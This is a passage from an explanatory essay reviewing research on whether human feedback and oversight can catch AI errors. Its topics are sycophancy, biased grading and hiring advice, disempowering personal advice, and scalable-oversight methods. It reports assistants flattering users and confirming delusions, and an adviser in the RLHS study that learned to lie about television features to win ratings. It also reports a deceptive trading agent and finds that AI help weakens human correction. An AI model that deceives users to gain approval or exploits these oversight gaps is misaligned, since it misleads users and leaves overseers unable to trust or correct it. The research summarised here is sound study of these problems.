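OpenAI and Anthropic both accept part of this objection. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company's models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Askell and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, warn against moralising and paternalism. They want Claude to express any concern about someone's choice of a legal but dangerous activity, then respect that choice.

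But a quarrel also affects the other person, whose reputation or job may depend on what the user does next. Honest advice also leaves the choice with the user. The woman can still confront her colleague after hearing there might be an innocent explanation. Flattery interferes with her judgement more than honest advice does, since in the experiments it changed how people saw their own conduct without their recognising it as flattery.

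This reply is weaker when the user is right. A woman's account of a controlling partner may be accurate, and an assistant that keeps asking her to see his side could make it harder for her to leave. A test that counts only undeserved agreement will miss this harm, so developers also need to measure how often the assistant doubts users who are telling the truth.

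## Grading and hiring, where unfairness shows only in the aggregate

Teachers who grade with AI and recruiters who use it to screen applicants also make decisions about people outside the conversation. They should be better at correcting the AI than someone in the middle of a quarrel, because they can read the student's work or the applicant's CV themselves, and it is their job to be fair.

### Harsh grades with an AI label

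*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the grade was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had, then asked what grade they would give the work.

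| Original grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair grade, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average gap for a colleague's grade. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected lenient grades.

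Most of the remaining error was unrelated to the label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made a harsh error, they removed only about half of it, although they could easily work out the fair grade from the list of right answers.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The label's effect was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a postgraduate degree and 0.49 for those who rated their technological skills highly. It was also large among humanities teachers, at 0.53. But Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the ranges of uncertainty overlap for some groups.

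It is not clear why only harsh grades benefited from the AI label, since ordinary automation bias would have protected lenient grades too. Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI seem competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades, though the gap was smaller for harsh ones. Teachers evidently deferred to the AI's harsh grades despite being wary of AI grading in general. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1 on a scale from −5 to 5.

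These teachers could at least see the error. Suppose instead that an AI gives one group of students half a point less than others for equally good essays. Two careful teachers could easily differ by half a point, so each grade would look reasonable. The unfairness would show only in the difference between the groups' averages.

### Choosing between equally good applicants

Hiring experiments show how easily people go along with this kind of bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen applicants and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who left out the fifth had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other, and either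 choice was defensible.

Each participant first chose without AI, then made three more decisions with simulated AI recommendations. These recommendations were neutral for one decision, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third. For the moderate bias, the researchers either copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models had favoured white applicants. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

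| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the severe bias a little, but copied the moderate bias almost exactly. A developer who trained on their choices would see people agreeing with a biased model and could mistake that for independent confirmation, even though people choosing without AI had shown no significant preference.

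Distrusting the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor still chose non-white applicants for well-paid jobs much more often when the AI recommended only those applicants. Taking an implicit association test first may also help. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when people took the test first. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Wilson and colleagues found that the test changed the overall pattern of choices but that none of the individual comparisons was significant. In choices between white and Asian applicants, the change came from people choosing Asian applicants less often for low-paid jobs.

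Wilson and colleagues recruited their participants online, and professionals might do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with AI advice. The researchers told those with AI advice whether their AI took gender and nationality into account.

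These professionals often ignored the advice, but they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, despite having evidence of its bias. Those who chose without AI advice favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. Money may have influenced them, since they were paid according to how well their chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

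They also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A developer who treated every override as a correction could therefore teach a fair system to discriminate.

Human review has worked better in at least one real setting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look through an AI's suggestions before searching for candidates themselves. Recruiters working alone treated men and women more equally than the AI did, and recruiters who checked the AI's suggestions first did best. The recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, so the jobs where they used them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender, which makes it harder for recruiters to discriminate but also harder for them to notice when the AI does.

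Jobindex trained its AI on replies from candidates whom recruiters had contacted. Suitable candidates whom recruiters never contacted could not reply, so the feedback contained no direct evidence that they had been overlooked.

### Why careful review is not enough

People can miss even an extreme bias that they see repeatedly. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants compared 20 pairs of applicants with an AI's help. Fourteen of the pairs contained a man and a woman, and the AI recommended the same gender in all 14. An AI equally likely to recommend either gender would do this about once in 8,000 times. Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time, yet only 8 of 294 reported any systematic bias.

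The question about what participants had noticed was open-ended and optional, so a few more may have spotted the bias without mentioning it. But 51 participants tried to work out how the AI chose, and suggested rules such as a preference for education or for the candidate on the left. They had enough evidence to find the real rule, but most were judging each pair separately and had no reason to keep count.

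With a smaller bias, keeping count might not help. Suppose an employer selects 30% of applicants from one group and 25% from an equally qualified second group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the probability of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap takes a very large sample.

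| Selection rates | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | about 60 |
| 30% and 20% | about 290 |
| 30% and 25% | about 1,250 |
| 30% and 29% | about 32,600 |

Recruiters at Jobindex view an average of 106 CVs per job. If 53 came from each group, the recruiter would select about 16 people from the advantaged group and 13 from the disadvantaged group. Luck can easily produce a gap of three. In nearly a third of such jobs, the recruiter would select at least as many people from the disadvantaged group as from the other.

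A manager who fills two posts a year would need about 12 years to see 2,500 CVs. An agency recruiter could see that many over about 24 jobs, but would have to record each applicant's group and result. Even then, the applicants for one job might not be comparable with those for another.

Reviewing each decision more carefully does not solve the problem. Out of 100 applicants from each group, the employer rejects 70 from the first and 75 from the second. Most of the 75 would have been rejected anyway, and the recruiter can probably give a sensible reason for rejecting any of them. Five more applicants from the second group would have succeeded at the first group's rate, but the files may not show which five.

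### Changing only the name

A *paired test* uses two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. In a 2004 study cited by Wilson and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

Such tests are easier to run on AI, because a tester can give a model the same CV twice and the first reading won't affect the second. Researchers at the University of Washington compared how three language models ranked CVs with different names. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. They never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

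Paired tests need fewer cases because differences in qualifications cancel out. Suppose an AI selects 30% of CVs under one name and 25% of the same CVs under another, and every CV that succeeds under the second name also succeeds under the first. Then 5% of CVs change result, all in favour of the first name. A test of 160 pairs has about an 80% chance of finding at least six changes. If the name had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If the AI were less consistent, with 10% of CVs succeeding only under the first name and 5% only under the second, detecting the same gap would take about 470 pairs.

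A teacher could use the same method by submitting one essay under two students' names. But a paired test reveals bias only in the attribute the tester thought to change. If an AI marks applicants down for career breaks, women may lose out even though changing the name on a CV makes no difference. Testing the AI alone also leaves out what recruiters do with its advice.

### Audits of real decisions

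Audits can detect these effects by comparing results across all applicants, but they need records that outsiders seldom have. In HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the experiment with Wilson, said that privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible for researchers to get.

Employers have the data, but few laws require them to audit their systems, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) pointed out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. The best-studied exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that employers may use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if those tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates or employees.

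The audit must report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

An employer that selected 30% of one group and 25% of another would have an impact ratio of 0.83, which meets the four-fifths rule. But if the second group had 1,250 applicants, about 60 more of them would have been selected at the first group's rate. An audit could therefore have enough data to detect the difference and still report a ratio that looks acceptable.

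Gerchick and colleagues studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found several problems, including missing demographic data. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.83. If it also rejected 200 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women is 250 in 1,200, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way.

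Audits may also measure the wrong thing. When a tool gives applicants scores, the law requires audits to report how often each group scores above the median. Two groups could do equally well by that measure while one takes eight of the top ten places, which matters if the employer interviews only ten people. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

Researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Most of the reports met the four-fifths rule, but the researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results, since publishing evidence of discrimination could invite a lawsuit. Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the absence of an audit does not prove that an employer has broken the law, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

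DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

Illinois has instead required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and has banned its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A ban gives employers a reason to avoid discrimination, but someone still has to detect it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to people's rights. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment suggests that such oversight will not prevent discrimination unless someone also monitors the results.

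### What complaints can reveal

The people the AI judges have the strongest reason to complain. Students are in a relatively good position to do so, because they get their work back and can compare grades with classmates. But students with unfairly low grades are much more likely to object than those with unfairly high ones, so complaints will mostly reveal grading that is too harsh.

A rejected applicant usually sees only her own result. Suppose two groups each have 1,250 applicants, with selection rates of 30% and 25%, and 2% of the rejected applicants in each group complain. The employer would receive about 18 complaints from the first group and 19 from the second. These nearly equal numbers would hide the difference in selection rates, which the employer could find in its selection records. One well-founded complaint can still be useful if it leads a regulator or court to demand those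 records.

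## Personal advice whose costs come later

A rejected applicant knows that she didn't get the job, but someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her partner may like the answer, act on it, and take months to find out that it was bad advice. If she rated the conversation, she did so long before then, so her rating doesn't reflect how the advice turned out.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for ones that carry this risk. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave the team access to the data.

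### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job. An assistant might give him a false idea of how well suited he is to other work, which distorts his beliefs. It might lead him to weigh titles and pay above the creative work he cares about, which distorts his value judgements. Or it might write a cover letter that plays up qualifications he isn't confident in, which he then sends unchanged.

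It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether that kind of conversation could have such an effect. They compare this to a doctor's influence over a patient. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but this influence does harm only if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interests. Many of the conversations they counted may therefore have done no harm.

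No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that had little relevance to the question, such as most coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the severity of each kind of distortion in each conversation, from none to severe. It also described what the user and the assistant had done, and software grouped similar descriptions so that a model could summarise each group without identifying anyone.

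| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

An assistant that confirmed a delusion, for example, received a severe rating for beliefs. These fractions are small, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

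The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. To check Opus, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same label 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to compare topics, but 50 conversations are too few to measure how often Opus calls a harmless conversation severe. If it did so once in every 2,000 conversations, these mistakes would make up nearly two-thirds of the severe cases for beliefs. The rates may also leave out real cases, because in a separate test the first filter threw out about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

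In the summaries, the distortion usually came from the assistant confirming what the user already suspected, most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. For example, it told the woman left off the email that her colleague felt threatened. The assistant rarely invented facts. Users generally asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back.

### How users rated these conversations

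Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

| Kind of distortion | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
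| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The last column partly reflects how the researchers found the cases, so it doesn't establish that people generally like this advice until they act on it and then regret it. For actions, the researchers looked for remarks such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent a message the assistant wrote, and someone who writes that will probably press thumbs-down. For beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is praise. The low ratings show that some people regretted what they did and returned to say so, but not how many others sent such messages and were happy with the result, or were unhappy and never came back.

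The figure for value judgements is the weakest. The researchers found no confirmed examples to test that classifier on, and it had detected no cases in the main sample of 1.5 million.

The above-average ratings for potential are more informative, because the researchers didn't use regret or praise to define it. The pattern also held in every subject area they examined. But people choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Many of these conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant's advice tend to leave, so those who stay that long may be easier to please. The safest reading is that users did not object to these conversations, and that a developer who trained on their ratings would have had no reason to discourage such conversations.

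Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Perhaps better models give users fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of what they rate. The share of rated conversations about software did fall. If this explanation is right, developers get a growing share of their feedback from the conversations where it is least reliable.

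### What a preference model rewards

Raw ratings are only one source of rewards, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a reward model that learns from comparisons between answers. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that tempt an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and an AI grader marked the disempowering ones, meaning those that took over that judgement. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among its choices changed little as the sets grew, so the model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged them. Training an assistant with this model would not push it strongly towards such answers, but would not protect users from them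 either.

One pair of answers shows how hard it is to decide which advice is disempowering. A divorcing father wants to know what to do that night about his daughter, who has thrown down her homework and is crying in her room. The higher-scoring answer told him to comfort her, let the homework go and not punish her. The other gave similar advice, but added that he knew his daughter best and asked which approach felt truer to him. The grader counted only the first as disempowering, though an exhausted parent could reasonably prefer it. Sharma and colleagues admit that their grader was noisy and sometimes rated identical advice differently because of phrases like "but you know best". The test may therefore partly measure whether an answer includes a token acknowledgment of the user's independence.

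### Why delay defeats correction

OpenAI blamed its sycophantic update on focusing too much on short-term feedback, but most feedback on advice is short-term, because people give it before they know how things turned out. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether to send an angry message to a relative, and another 1,000 ask a more cautious assistant the same question. A tenth of each group rates the answer immediately.

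| | "Send it" | "Talk to them first" |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up among 100 immediate ratings | 90 | 80 |
| People who regret following the advice a month later | 400 | 100 |
| Late thumbs-down, if 2% of those people return | 8 | 2 |
| Final share of thumbs-up | 83% | 78% |

Four times as many people regret sending the message, but training on these ratings would favour the advice to send it. Training would favour the other advice only if more than about 4% of the people with regrets returned to the conversation to say so.

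Users would also have to blame the advice. Relationships break down for many reasons, and a user can't see what would have happened if she had waited. If her sister stops calling, she may blame her sister's character, especially if the assistant has already called the sister toxic.

When advice has changed what someone believes, they may never recognize that it was wrong. A man convinced that his family is spying on him can treat their alarm as proof. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users adopted elaborate false beliefs and appeared to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated, but most kept their beliefs. If asked a year later, many would presumably tell the developer that the assistant had helped.

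Harm is harder to judge when a person's values change. Suppose the man who quit his job for a better title comes to care about titles and is glad he left. He would have objected before but approves now, so neither reaction settles whether the assistant harmed him. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, but they accept that choosing to defer to someone else is not always a loss. They allow that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer.

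### Asking after the outcome

The obvious remedy is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shortcut in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. The researchers trained small models to advise simulated customers, who couldn't see the full product details. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $500 when a $400 product would have done scored 0.8.

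When an AI judge rated each conversation as soon as it ended, ratings rose during training while the customers' true score fell below zero. The adviser had learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the judge saw how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation, ratings and true scores both rose. Liang and colleagues also report that this method led to better purchases and higher satisfaction in a study with people.

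An immediate rating depends on what the adviser has led the customer to expect, so false claims can raise it. The simulator removes this reason to lie, even if it is somewhat inaccurate, because it generates the outcome without using the adviser's claims.

But a customer would discover her television's resolution soon after unpacking it. A mistake about the resolution is therefore an experience error, which the simulation only reveals sooner. A simulator asked about the woman's email would have to guess that a manager had requested a short list of recipients. If it knew no more than the assistant, it could easily predict that the confrontation would go well.

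Developers could also ask real users. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with people from time to time, and recommend randomised trials. A developer could randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant and ask everyone a month later whether they were still speaking to the relative they had quarrelled with. A difference between the groups would reveal the effect of the advice even if no user had connected the outcome with the advice. Factual questions like this would also detect some of the harm to people who remain delighted with the assistant. But a trial of personal advice might take so long that the developer would have replaced the model before it finished, whereas Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours.

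Such trials are possible. Sharma and colleagues cite two of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to people's wellbeing.

### Satisfaction, loyalty and the duty to know

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is cheaper, and OpenAI has promised to do it, but a user with a lasting false belief will count as a success. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains when relying on such a measure becomes a wrong. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, makes decisions that affect another person's interests and has a duty to put those interests first. Lange argues that developers are fiduciaries for people who use an assistant over a long period.

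On this view, a developer that relies on user satisfaction is at first only failing in competence, since satisfaction is an imperfect guide to what is good for users. The developer becomes disloyal if it knows the measure fails and doesn't fix it because that would reduce engagement. Measures tied to keeping customers create a conflict of interest from the start, even if no user is harmed. Sharma and colleagues' results make it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about the problems with ratings.

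The argument for monitoring starts from the fact that developers control how an assistant behaves, while users can't inspect its training. Developers also present the assistant, through its design, as acting for its users, which invites them to rely on it. Lange treats this invitation as an undertaking, which creates duties whatever the terms of service say. One is a duty of care, which includes finding out what competent decisions require. A user who reads one reply at a time can't see her beliefs drifting over months, but a developer with data from many users can detect the pattern. On this argument, a developer that could look for the pattern but chooses not to breaches its duty of care, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

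Lange accepts that the duty requires only reasonable efforts, but doesn't want developers to decide alone what is reasonable. Outside reviewers with no commercial ties should be able to examine a claim that monitoring costs too much, and to publish what they find.

Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that conflicts of interest are inherent in the platforms' business, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the theory to extended use of assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. The case for monitoring doesn't depend on whether Lange is right. If only the developer holds the records that would reveal a harm, someone has to make the developer check them or get access to them.

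Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell assistants about their marriages and illnesses, and a company can notice what users miss only by observing those users more closely. Lange acknowledges that this gives the developer more power over them. A company could also design its product so that it can't detect harm, and cite privacy as the reason. Lange would judge such a design by the developer's reasons, since protecting privacy legitimately limits the duty but avoiding knowledge of harm does not. But a company may have both reasons and write down only the better one. Lange leaves open how to weigh monitoring against encryption and consent.

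Sharma and colleagues' method is a partial compromise between protecting privacy and detecting harm. Researchers saw only summaries, but the method examined each conversation separately, while the drift that worries Lange happens across many. Anthropic says that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges, and that studying users as a whole could help. That would require linking each person's conversations over weeks or months. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. This protects users' privacy, but it made slow harms harder to see, because the researchers had to use rated conversations to study trends.

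Finding a harm also doesn't settle what to do about it. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. Even if the developer is right and announces the change, Lange thinks it exceeds its authority by imposing its own idea of the good on people who never agreed to it. Lange would demand a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that leaves the choice to users. Given that setting, though, the man who thinks his family is spying on him would probably turn the pushback off.

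### Testing assistants against experts' standards

Outsiders without access to conversations can test how assistants behave. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned expert proposals and existing tests into 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. For each measure, one AI played teenagers and adults who tried to make the assistant fail in conversations of up to six exchanges, and another AI judged the result.

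Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desired behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1% of the time. They did worse on measures of users' agency and purpose, at 56.0% and 43.9%. The models differed most in avoiding harm, with rates from 29.8% to 68.4%.

In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether to leave a secure job for a better one in another city. The model first helped the user compare costs, prospects and distance from friends. When the user grew frustrated with conditional advice, it said, "Turn down this offer." When challenged about the change, it admitted that it had sounded too certain. The user's first complaint was a correction in the ordinary sense, and training on it would have taught the model to decide for people.

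The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The standards are also open to dispute. The AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases used to check it, but on one measure, support for a user's learning, pairs of experts agreed only 44% of the time. Every model failed every test of whether it avoids intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit those tests before blaming the models.

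ImpactBench doesn't depend on users' approval, so an assistant can't pass by pleasing them. But it measures what the assistant does, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a pass doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent or less lonely. Six exchanges also can't reveal a belief that takes months to form. The researchers recommend combining the tests with evidence from real users, which could show whether people advised by the best-scoring models are better off.

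## Overseers helped by AI

ImpactBench uses an AI as the judge. A developer can instead have a person judge with help from an AI, which is the usual plan in scalable oversight. With good help, people could correct errors they miss on their own, though bad help would add the model's mistakes to theirs.

### Critics, debate and splitting the task

A *critic* is a model that looks for faults in another model's output and describes them to the judge. The judge then only has to check whether a reported fault is real, which is usually easier than finding it. The best-known early example is CriticGPT (2024), which looked for bugs in code. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that CriticGPT improved individual people's work, but that people using it did no better than the AI alone.

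In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each copy gains by exposing the other's false claims. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, when only the debaters could read the text, debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for whichever answer the researchers assign. Experiments in 2024 found a similar benefit under the same condition, but without it, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

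Developers can also split a task into parts that are easier to judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide hard questions into parts and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that needed a web search and by 25 points on questions about long stories, though the whole test had only 122 questions. The method failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced parts about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

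### Doing better without catching errors

Samuel Bowman and colleagues had a more encouraging early result in 2022, when they found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

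Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and a model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the rest. Alone, she scores about 55 by guessing the answers she doesn't know, and the model scores 70. Together they score 82, because she corrects the model's 12 errors on the questions she knows. That is better than either alone, but she misses the model's other 18 errors. If a better model makes errors only on questions she can't answer, she will correct none of them.

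The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they may have talked longer about harder questions. It also can't explain the gains on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full. But it shows why a team's score can be a poor measure of oversight.

### A flat average that hides a loss

Shi and colleagues measured directly how often people were right when a model was wrong. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on subjects that included facts, deception, bias and unsafe plans. People judged the questions either unaided or with one of two forms of help:

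- **Suggested answers:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three likely answers, each with a short reason. The researchers showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, to discourage people from just taking its favourite.
- **Split task:** Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could change those and answered the rest.

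Three people judged each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. *Accuracy on model-wrong items* is the share of questions people get right among those a model gets wrong, where a correction would be useful. *Accuracy on model-right items* is the same measure for the questions the model gets right, where people can do well by agreeing with it.

| Help, and the model used for comparison | Model-wrong items | Model-right items | All items |
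|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| Split task with Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but people corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors when they saw them. Sonnet alone got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Unaided people got 127 of those right, while people with its suggestions got 71 right. On the other 653 questions, the suggestions raised the number of right answers from 498 to 546. The result was 56 fewer useful corrections and 48 more right answers that the developer already had from the model. With the split task, overall accuracy rose by two points, while useful corrections fell by about 40%.

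These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and had no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But accuracy on items the model got wrong fell by a similar amount with both forms of help, and it also fell when the researchers scored people individually. The raters were not specialists, and the researchers chose datasets that were difficult for models, so the figures do not measure how often people could correct a model in ordinary use.

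Part of the loss came from weak assistants. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. The assistant had no web search for these questions, although the version of Sonnet used for comparison did.

People were also bad at choosing among the suggestions. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion chose the right one in a test of deception, and 16% did in a test of which reply a user had preferred. They would have done better by picking at random. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its reasons probably persuaded them.

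In one deception case, an assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the case for calling it deceptive, but also an argument that the statement about having no information was truthful. Two of the three raters who saw the suggestions accepted that argument.

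Splitting the task into parts often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. In another case, three raters chose between two replies to someone worried about how streaming had changed the art of writing. The answers Gemini filled in about the replies' quality looked like separate checks but repeated a single preference for one reply. All three raters picked that reply, though the user had preferred the other.

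### Deception, bias and unsafe plans

Unaided people had the larger advantage on questions about deception, where they were often right when the models were wrong. In one group of tests, a trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. People did better in these cases because they made fewer false accusations. They correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while Sonnet cleared only 2 that people called deceptive. But Sonnet caught 4 deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

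People were generally not good at detecting deception. On the dataset that contained the trading reports, the unaided groups were right less than half the time, and Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 6 points. The split task had failed completely for Xu and colleagues, but it did not for Shi and colleagues. It may have helped that Shi and colleagues had changed the method so that the model explained how each part related to the purpose of the check.

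On questions about bias, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The questions drew on legislation and medical sources, and tested whether people knew when a difference between groups matters. An assistant can supply that kind of knowledge, but it could not have shown a recruiter a bias visible only across many applicants. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 120 questions. On the half reserved for testing, people with Sonnet's suggestions got 69% right, up from 38%, but Sonnet alone got 84.5% right.

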